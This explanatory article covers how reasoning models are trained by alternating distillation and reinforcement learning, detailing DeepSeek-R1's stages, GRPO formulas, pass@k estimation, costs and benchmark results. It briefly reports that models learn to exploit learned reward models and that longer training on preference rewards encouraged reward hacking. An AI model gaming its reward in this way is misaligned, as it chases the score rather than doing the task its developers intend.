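# Alternating distillation and reinforcement learning in the training of reasoning models

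## What are distillation and reinforcement learning, and how can they alternate?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, sometimes thousands of words, before answering. The first prominent examples were o1, from OpenAI, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers build such models largely with two methods. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce text that another model wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems and learns from the scores its attempts receive. Many developers now alternate the two. They use RL to produce a model that solves more problems, train a fresh or different model on the first model's best answers, and then apply RL to the new model.

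### Base models and supervised fine-tuning

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions or reason at length. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast amount of text, so a base model simply continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

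Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this into a habit of answering. A developer collects prompts $x$ with example answers $y$, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) to make those answers more probable. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the loss that training pushes down is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the example's next token, given the prompt and the example so far. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the example's tokens. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logs are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.03. Most of the loss comes from the last token, so training does the most to raise that token's probability.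 The formula is the same as in pre-training, except that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

This loss measures how closely the model matches the example, token by token, regardless of whether the example is correct. If the example contains a wrong sum, SFT trains the model to write the wrong sum, and it gives no credit for a valid solution that takes another route. Training also differs from use because during SFT the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, whereas in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

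For reasoning models, the examples are reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that comes before a final answer (also called chain of thought). People can write these, but slowly and perhaps not very well for the purpose. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) argues that human solutions often omit the steps where a solver reflects on and verifies the work. So the traces usually come from another model.

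### Distillation

Once another model writes the examples, SFT becomes distillation. The model that writes is the teacher and the model in training is the student.

Distillation originally meant training the student to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token, including the tokens that the teacher didn't pick. Extending this to whole answers would require a sum over every possible answer, which no computer can carry out. Lambert recounts that in 2016 Kim and Rush replaced the sum with one high-probability answer that the teacher generates. The loss then becomes the negative log-probability of that answer's tokens. Apart from the averaging, this is the SFT loss on an answer written by the teacher.

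One practical consequence is that distillation in this form needs the teacher's text and nothing else. It needs neither the teacher's weights nor its token probabilities, and teacher and student can split text into tokens differently. (On-policy distillation, a newer variant in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores its tokens, asks for more access.)

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

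In RL, the model writes several answers of its own instead of being given one to learn from. Each answer is scored, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For reasoning problems, the score is usually a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the answer. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box, and a few lines of code extract it and return 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the checking program runs the model's code against tests.

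Such a check covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward of 1 as a sound derivation. It also restricts RL to problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its RL questions for this reason, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

A raw score of 1 isn't very informative on its own. On an easy problem almost every answer gets it, and on a hard one it is rare and worth learning from. RL algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, roughly the reward to expect from this model on this problem. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the earlier standard, trains a second network to predict the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also from DeepSeek, introduced an algorithm that does without it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of $G$ answers to the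 same question, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as the baseline. Each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then adjusts the weights to raise

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

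The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Clipping removes any further gain in the objective once the ratio has moved past a band around 1 in the favoured direction, which keeps each update small. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, though many later recipes drop this term.

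For example, if 4 of the 16 sampled answers in a group are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is $4/16 = 0.25$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantages add up to zero, since $4 \times 1.73 \approx 12 \times 0.58$, with the small difference due to rounding.

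The same calculation for other groups of 16:

| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | – |

A lone success gets a very large advantage, which is sensible if it shows the model a solution that it rarely finds. The update for the question as a whole is another matter. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with 1/0 rewards, and leaving clipping and the drift penalty aside, the update equals

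$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ is the number of correct answers, $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in weight space that makes the correct answers more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. So the standard deviation in the advantage's denominator is also the multiplier on the whole update. It is largest for an even split and shrinks towards either end.

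When none of the 16 answers is correct ($k = 0$), every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing except the drift penalty, in recipes that keep it. Even if one answer was a single slip away from the solution and the other 15 were nonsense, GRPO with a 1/0 reward treats them all alike. The advantages are also zero when all 16 answers are correct, but then the model has little left to learn from the question.

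If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 gives no learning signal about 85% of the time, and for one it solves once in a thousand tries, 98% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, and calculated that 44% of groups would give no signal at a group size of 8. Lambert reports that many developers filter their problems, restricting RL to those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't help the model learn to solve the problems it can't already solve.

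SFT has no such threshold. A teacher's correct solution produces a loss, and therefore an update, even if the student would never have found that solution alone. This difference is the simplest reason to use both methods in one pipeline.

### Rejection sampling, and one full round

*DeepSeekMath* describes these methods as one family. Each computes the change to the model's parameters that would make a piece of text more probable, then multiplies that change by a coefficient. The methods differ in where the text comes from and how the coefficient is set. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the current model generates the text and the coefficient depends on the advantage, so it can be negative.

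Rejection sampling falls between distillation and reinforcement learning. A developer draws several answers per problem from a model and runs SFT on those that pass a check. The name comes from statistics, where it means sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly by drawing from an easier one and rejecting some of the draws. According to Lambert, the method is widely used but poorly documented, and successful implementations draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

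RL makes a model a much better source of correct traces. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, sixteen draws give 0.8 correct traces on average, and 44% of the time they give none. If RL raises the rate to 50%, sixteen draws give eight correct traces on average and almost never give none. The developer can then be selective and keep, for example, only the readable ones. Selection also matters because answers to easy problems pass the check far more often than answers to hard ones, so keeping every correct answer produces a dataset full of easy problems. Keeping a fixed number of answers per problem is the obvious remedy.

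Samples also become less useful as the model changes. In one experiment, *DeepSeekMath* trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own filtered answers, and compared drawing all the answers from the initial model with drawing them from the model as it changed during training. The two methods did about equally well early on, but fresh sampling later did clearly better on both benchmarks. The size of the gap may not carry over to other models, since the experiment used only one small model. A plausible explanation for the gap is that the more a model changes, the less its old answers resemble what it would write now. This is a reason to draw new traces after each stretch of RL.

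Put together, the cycle runs like this:

1. Take a base model and run SFT on reasoning traces from a teacher. If this stage is small and comes before any RL, developers call it a cold start. The result is a model that writes traces in the intended form and solves some of the training problems.
2. Run RL from there. Sample a group of answers to each problem, check them, update the weights, and repeat for many steps. Save a checkpoint, that is, a copy of the weights at that point.
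3. Use the checkpoint to answer a large pool of problems several times each. Keep answers that pass the check and whatever other filters the developer cares about.
4. Run SFT on the kept answers, then start RL again.

Each round consists of a distillation stage followed by an RL stage. Rejection sampling then selects outputs from the RL-trained model to use as distillation data in the next round. DeepSeek-R1 alternated SFT and RL in this way.

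The kept answers can train the checkpoint that wrote them, a smaller model, or the original base model. Restarting from the base model discards every change that RL made to the weights, so the new model can learn what RL achieved only from the text of those answers.

### Where the teacher comes from

So far the teacher has been an earlier checkpoint from the same project. The standard example is DeepSeek-R1's cold start, which used traces from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a precursor that DeepSeek had trained by RL alone. The developer knows how such a teacher was trained, has its weights and can sample from it without limit. The weakness is that the traces contain nothing new to the project.

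Other developers train several specialist models of their own, one for mathematics, another for coding and so on, and distil them all into one student. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, has more than ten such teachers. Separate teams can work on the specialists in parallel. Lambert describes the change as trading depth for breadth, with fewer successive versions of the model and more experts trained side by side.

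The teacher can also be another organisation's model. The SFT data for Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert co-wrote in 2024, came partly from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. OpenThoughts, a public dataset of 1.2 million reasoning examples, came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Anyone can download the weights of Llama or QwQ, while GPT-4o is available only as a service. In either case, the student's developer had no say in how the teacher was trained and can see only part of what went into it.

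It also isn't always clear whether a model had an outside teacher. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that some web pages in its base model's pre-training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The company says it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training.

### Measuring what a model can solve

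Comparing these methods requires a measure that distinguishes solving a problem reliably from solving it at all. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. One model solves each problem half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With ten attempts per problem, the first model reaches 0.999, while the second stays at 0.5 regardless of the number of attempts. A model's reasoning boundary is the set of problems it can solve given many attempts, and pass@k at large $k$ measures it.

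Sampling exactly $k$ answers and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the estimator that most people now use. Draw $n \geq k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers from the $n$ that contain only wrong answers. In the earlier group, where $n = 16$ and $c = 4$, there are $\binom{12}{2} = 66$ all-wrong pairs among $\binom{16}{2} = 120$, so pass@2 is $1 - 66/120 = 0.45$. Pass@4 is 0.73 and pass@8 is 0.96. When fewer than $k$ answers are wrong, every selection includes a correct one, so the estimate is 1.

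Plugging the observed success rate into $1 - (1 - c/n)^k$ instead gives 0.44 for $k = 2$ and 0.68 for $k = 4$. This method is biased low because the failure term $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, so random error in the estimate of $p$ raises that term on average. The estimator above is unbiased at any $n$, but it is still noisy when $n$ is small. Sample counts vary in practice. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on code-generation benchmarks, mentions one evaluation that drew 200 samples per problem from open models and 20 from models behind a paid interface.

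A model's pass@16 on a problem is also the chance that a GRPO group of 16 answers includes at least one correct one, or that 16 draws of rejection sampling yield a correct trace to keep. When pass@16 is close to zero, RL has almost no correct answers to reinforce, and the model produces almost no correct traces to train the next model on.

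## How did DeepSeek-R1 chain its training stages?

A separate RL run produced the first teacher for DeepSeek-R1, which then went through two rounds of distillation and RL. Lambert considers this the clearest documented recipe for a reasoning model. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, described the stages but gave few settings and no scores for the intermediate checkpoints. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reported scores for every stage. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* has the same scores, along with long supplements on data, settings and costs. The figures below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

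DeepSeek-R1's training starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had already trained this base model into an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, which is also used for several tasks in the pipeline. The intermediate checkpoints are called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Model | Starting weights | Training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL on reasoning problems, 10,400 steps |
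| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of rewritten R1-Zero traces (cold start) |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | RL on reasoning problems |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on 804,745 examples, most of them Dev2's filtered answers |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL, 1,700 steps, with general tasks added in the last 400 |

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without SFT, applying GRPO directly to the base model, because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score. DeepSeek used no learned reward model here because it had found that models learn to exploit reward models in large-scale RL.

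At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so each update used 512 answers and the whole run used about 5.3 million. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶. The sampling temperature was 1, meaning the model sampled tokens from its unadjusted probabilities. The weight $\beta$ of the drift penalty was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed, but not how far it could move from the base model.

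The supplements to *DeepSeek-R1* list about 80,000 reasoning prompts for RL: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps at 32 questions per step, a total of 332,800 questions, which DeepSeek gives as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a set of about 208,000 questions, so either R1-Zero trained on more than the list contains or one of the figures is wrong.

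Over the run, R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. Hard problems had the most room for improvement. On MATH, a benchmark that rates its problems' difficulty from 1 to 5, accuracy at level 5 rose from about 0.55 to 0.90, while accuracy at the easiest levels reached 0.90 to 0.95 early and stayed there.

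The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek presents this as reflection that the model developed on its own. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. But at about step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and it credits this change with a jump in both score and length. Some of the late rise in "wait" may come from the higher limit. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the *Nature* article, says it is premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

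How well pure RL worked also depended on the base model. In early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, answers got longer and more repetitive without real improvement on AIME. DeepSeek saw large gains only after moving to models with at least 32 billion parameters.

R1-Zero solved problems well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions about things like format and length, it scored 46.6, down from the base model's 58.6 before any RL. This isn't very surprising, since the reward covered only correct answers and the use of a pair of tags.

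### Rewriting the traces for a cold start

DeepSeek says it added the cold start mainly for product reasons. It wanted traces that users would find natural to read, in one language and in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that the vivid reasoning is largely a product of DeepSeek's own engineering.

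The work went roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning prompts and sampled several traces for each from R1-Zero, at temperature 1.
2. It kept traces with a correct final answer and a readable format. A mathematics library compared the answers, and simple rules caught repetition and mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more conversational style. DeepSeek used these as examples to prompt a language model to rewrite more in the same way.
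4. DeepSeek-V3 cleaned up the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question. R1-Zero's closing summary gave only the final answer, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short worked solution from each trace, under instructions to add no new reasoning steps.
5. People checked the rewritten traces.

DeepSeek also had to create tests for 7,655 coding problems, which it collected from two competition websites that don't publish their test cases. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate candidate tests. DeepSeek then used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept only the remaining tests that exposed known faulty submissions.

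Dev1 learned to reason from edited versions of R1-Zero's output. R1-Zero found the solutions, while DeepSeek-V3 and the annotators largely determined how they were written. DeepSeek acknowledges that the editing may have lost something, since the raw traces might have potential beyond what people currently recognise as good reasoning.

Accounts differ on the size of this dataset. Lambert gives more than 100,000 examples, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, calls it a large collection. Thousands is the better figure, because both versions of the R1 paper give it and the revised version attributes Dev1's weak results in mathematics to the dataset's limited size.

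DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these traces for two or three passes, in batches of 128 examples. The learning rate started at 5 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten times the rate it used in RL, and fell to a tenth of its starting value by the end.

### The first RL stage

Dev1 then went through the same kind of RL as R1-Zero, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions and the same learning rate, drift penalty and temperature. The maximum answer length stayed at 32,768 tokens. According to the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, this stage ran until performance on reasoning tasks converged. Neither version gives the number of steps.

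DeepSeek set GRPO's clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ to 10, whereas it is commonly around 0.2. This puts the bounds on the probability ratio at −9 and 11, but the lower bound has no effect because a ratio of two probabilities can't be negative. Clipping only starts once a favoured answer has become eleven times as probable as it was when the model wrote it. DeepSeek reports that smaller values of $\varepsilon$ cut off the learning signal for many tokens and made the model worse, and that larger values can make training unstable.

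The other change was a reward for keeping to one language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

DeepSeek added the language-consistency reward directly to the other rewards, so a trace entirely in the target language gained 1, the same as for a correct mathematical answer. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of each group of 16 traces, so the language reward cancels when all of them keep to the target language. It affects training only when some traces mix languages more than others.

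DeepSeek tested this reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model that also tended to mix languages. The reward kept the language of the traces consistent, whereas without it the mixing got worse as RL went on. Mathematics scores stayed about the same with the reward, but coding scores fell slightly, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability. This stage produced Dev2.

### Rejection sampling and a return to the base model

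Dev2 became the teacher for the second round. DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from it and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. RL had needed problems that a rule could check, but this dataset could also include problems where DeepSeek-V3 judged Dev2's answer against a reference answer. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples.

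About 200,000 more examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. DeepSeek took many of them from the data it had used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 and added software engineering examples such as program repair. For some tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reasoning trace to go before the answer. One published example is a request for a short poem ending in the words "was tentacles all along". In the trace, the model considers the theme and rhyme scheme before writing the poem. Simple queries such as "hello" got no trace.

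The supplements break the dataset down by domain. The last column multiplies the number of examples by their average length.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

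The dataset has about 4.3 billion tokens, far fewer than the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train the base model. Mathematics and code make up 92% of the tokens. General tasks account for more than a fifth of the examples but only 6% of the tokens, because their answers are short. Nearly all the examples are single exchanges, which DeepSeek says may limit R1 in longer conversations. DeepSeek also used this dataset to train six smaller models by SFT alone.

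DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base in both the cold start and the second SFT stage, according to the revised paper's supplement on training settings. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* says the same of the second stage in its introduction and its description of that stage, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also notes that training started anew from the base model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers R1 as well, wrongly describes the second stage as further training of the RL checkpoint, Dev2. The mistake is easy to make from the revised paper's main text, which says only that DeepSeek applied rejection sampling and SFT once more.

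R1's training therefore used text generated by R1-Zero and by the model from the first RL stage, but not their weights. DeepSeek trained the released model from the base model with one SFT stage and 1,700 steps of RL, about a sixth as many steps as R1-Zero had.

### The second RL stage

DeepSeek kept most of the earlier RL settings for the last stage but lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7, because higher values now led to incoherent text. For the first 1,300 of the 1,700 steps, the model trained on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards and the language reward. DeepSeek added general instructions and preference rewards only for the last 400 steps.

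A preference reward comes from a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people (or in this case another model) would prefer. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order because models acting as judges tend to favour one position. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and ensured that winning and losing answers were similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to prefer long ones. It trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

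The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, so the reasoning was not rewarded for pleasing users. The safety reward model scored the whole output, including the reasoning.

DeepSeek added the preference rewards only at the end because longer training on them encouraged reward hacking. This may also explain why the last stage is so much shorter than R1-Zero's run.

The settings of the three RL runs compare as follows:

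| | R1-Zero | First RL stage of R1 | Second RL stage of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,400 | not stated | 1,700 |
| Temperature | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Maximum answer length in tokens | 32,768, later 65,536 | 32,768 | not stated separately |
| Rewards | accuracy, format | as R1-Zero, plus language | as first stage, plus preference rewards in the last 400 steps |

### What the training cost

DeepSeek reports its costs in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one Nvidia H800 graphics processor (GPU), and assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

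| | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 (both SFT and both RL stages) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

These figures leave out the pre-training of the base model and the trial runs on smaller models. R1's four stages appear as a single entry, so their separate costs aren't known.

R1-Zero accounted for more than two-thirds of the total training cost. In the finished pipeline, DeepSeek used it to generate the traces behind a few thousand cold-start examples, which made those examples very expensive. A developer who could get comparable traces elsewhere would avoid the largest expense. R1-Zero was also a research result in its own right, and DeepSeek released its weights.

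The totals also allow a rough estimate of how many steps the first RL stage took. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or about 69 seconds each. At that pace, the second RL stage would have taken about 32 of the 80 hours that DeepSeek reports for R1 on the same machines. The remaining 48 hours included both SFT stages, so the first RL stage could have had at most about 2,500 steps. Steps take longer when answers are longer, so the true number could be quite different. Still, the first RL stage was probably several times shorter than R1-Zero's run.

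### The results, stage by stage

The table shows some of the scores that Guo and colleagues report for each model. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, a judging model compares the tested model's answers to open-ended requests with a reference model's answers.

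| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
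| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

After the cold start, Dev1 scores 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 30 points below it on CNMO, but 25 points above it on IF-Eval. Dev1 was trained from the base model, not from R1-Zero, so its lower math scores reflect the gap between a teacher and a student trained on a few thousand of the teacher's rewritten solutions, rather than a loss of ability. The base model scored 15.6 on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training, so those examples took Dev1 most of the way to its teacher's score. Dev1 outscores R1-Zero on both competitive programming benchmarks.

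**Dev2.** RL on reasoning problems adds 15 points on AIME and 16 on CNMO. It has little effect on open-ended requests, with AlpacaEval rising by 6 points and ArenaHard falling by 4. Much as with R1-Zero, RL mostly improves performance on the kinds of tasks it rewards.

**Dev3.** Dev3 kept Dev2's reasoning ability on these tests, even though training restarted from the base model. AIME rises from 74.0 to 78.1 and CNMO from 73.9 to 77.3, while GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench barely change. A student can outscore its teacher because it learns only from reasoning traces that led to correct answers, while the teacher's score also counts its failures. The AIME and CNMO gains are small, though. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 4.1 points is little more than one problem. The largest gain, 19 points on Aider-Polyglot, probably comes more from the new software engineering data, as DeepSeek suggests. Some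 knowledge scores fell at this stage, including a drop from 91.9 to 86.4 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions.

The second RL stage, which produces R1, raises AlpacaEval by 25 points and ArenaHard by 17. DeepSeek describes the gains in code and mathematics as marginal. The gains on AIME and LiveCodeBench are small, but the Codeforces rating rises by 283 points, its largest gain in any stage.

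LiveCodeBench sorts its problems by difficulty, and nearly all the improvement was on the harder ones. R1-Zero already solved 98% of the easy problems. On the hard ones, the five models scored 17%, 23%, 30%, 33% and 34%. Most of that gain came by Dev2, and the second round added about 4 points.

R1 scores lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond (71.5 against 75.8) and CNMO 2024 (78.8 against 88.1), and DeepSeek marks both of R1-Zero's scores as statistically significant. DeepSeek doesn't discuss the reason, but possible causes include the rewriting of the traces, the language reward, and the smaller amount of RL behind R1's weights. The CNMO result deserves some weight because the base model's pre-training data ends in July 2024, before the competition. AIME 2024 took place before that cutoff, and DeepSeek's filters for leaked test questions can't catch paraphrases. But all five models share one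 base model, so a leak would probably have helped all of them and doesn't obviously explain why the two competitions rank R1 and R1-Zero differently.

The comparison also depends on the version of the paper. In the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero scored 71.0 on AIME and 73.3 on GPQA Diamond. The revised version changes both scores without explaining why. R1-Zero's scores on MATH-500 (a set of competition problems), LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are the same in both versions, which counts against the idea that DeepSeek simply tested a later checkpoint. The revision cuts R1's AIME lead over R1-Zero from 8.8 points to 1.9, about half a problem, and puts Dev2, which had been 3 points ahead, behind R1-Zero. The revised figures are therefore much weaker evidence than the 2025 ones that training in several stages produces better reasoning than pure RL.

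### The missing control runs

DeepSeek argues that the pipeline needs both methods because RL finds ways of reasoning that human examples don't contain, while SFT covers tasks, such as creative writing, that have no reliable reward. This is a reasonable argument for using both, but one round of each would be enough. It doesn't explain why a developer should alternate them or go back to the base model in between. It also doesn't fully fit the results, since the largest jump on open-ended requests came from RL with preference rewards.

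The stage-by-stage scores can't isolate the effect of any one change because each stage changes several things at once. Between Dev2 and Dev3, DeepSeek switched from RL to SFT, went back to the base model's weights, included problems that a rule couldn't check, and added about 200,000 general examples. Any of these could have produced the four-point gain on AIME or made it smaller.

Three further runs would have separated these effects, but DeepSeek reports none of them. Fine-tuning Dev2 itself on the same 804,745 examples would have isolated the effect of the restart. Applying the second RL stage directly to Dev2 would have shown whether the second SFT stage was necessary. The third run would have continued R1-Zero's training with the 46,000 GPU-hours used for everything else, enough for about 4,700 more steps at R1-Zero's average pace.

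Other researchers can't easily fill the gap, because DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero but did not publish the training data with the *Nature* article, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Without Dev2 and the 804,745 examples, an outside group would have to rebuild most of the pipeline before testing any one part.

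## Why not simply run reinforcement learning once, for longer?

In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), Lambert wrote that when DeepSeek stopped training R1-Zero, its accuracy and the length of its answers both looked as if they could keep rising. He thought laboratories stop anyway because the field moves so fast that they gain more by starting the next experiment once a run nears saturation than by pursuing the last 1%.

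This explains why a developer would stop a run, but not why the next run should begin from a distilled model. The last RL checkpoint already exists, and the developer could resume training from it without any preparation. A distillation stage is therefore worth adding only if it offers something that more RL from that checkpoint wouldn't.

### Problems the model almost never solves

On hard problems, GRPO often learns nothing because no answer in the group is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains at least one correct answer with probability $1-(1-p)^G$:

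| Chance of solving the problem | Group of 16 | Group of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 40% |
| 1% | 15% | 99% |
| 5% | 56% | almost 100% |

With groups of 16 answers, a problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time gives a training signal in about one group out of 63. R1-Zero made only 1.6 passes through its problems, so it would probably never have produced a correct answer to such a problem. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, more than half of the groups include a correct answer.

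A distillation stage can raise the success rate from 0.1% to 5%. If the traces come from a stronger model, they can include solutions that the student would never have found. Self-distillation is more limited, because the model must have found a solution at least once. But rejection sampling can draw many more samples than an RL group of 16. A thousand draws at 0.1% produce at least one correct answer 63% of the time, and SFT can then train on that answer several times.

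In *Iris* (2026), AllSpark Team trained two web-search agents by alternating SFT and RL. After each stretch of RL, the team looked for questions that the model had solved at least once but in no more than half of its attempts. For each question, it kept the shortest successful attempt, provided it used a minimum number of searches and page reads, which excluded lucky guesses. The team then fine-tuned the model on these attempts and resumed RL. The team argues that SFT reinforces a rare success directly, whereas in GRPO the effect of a success depends on the other attempts in its group.

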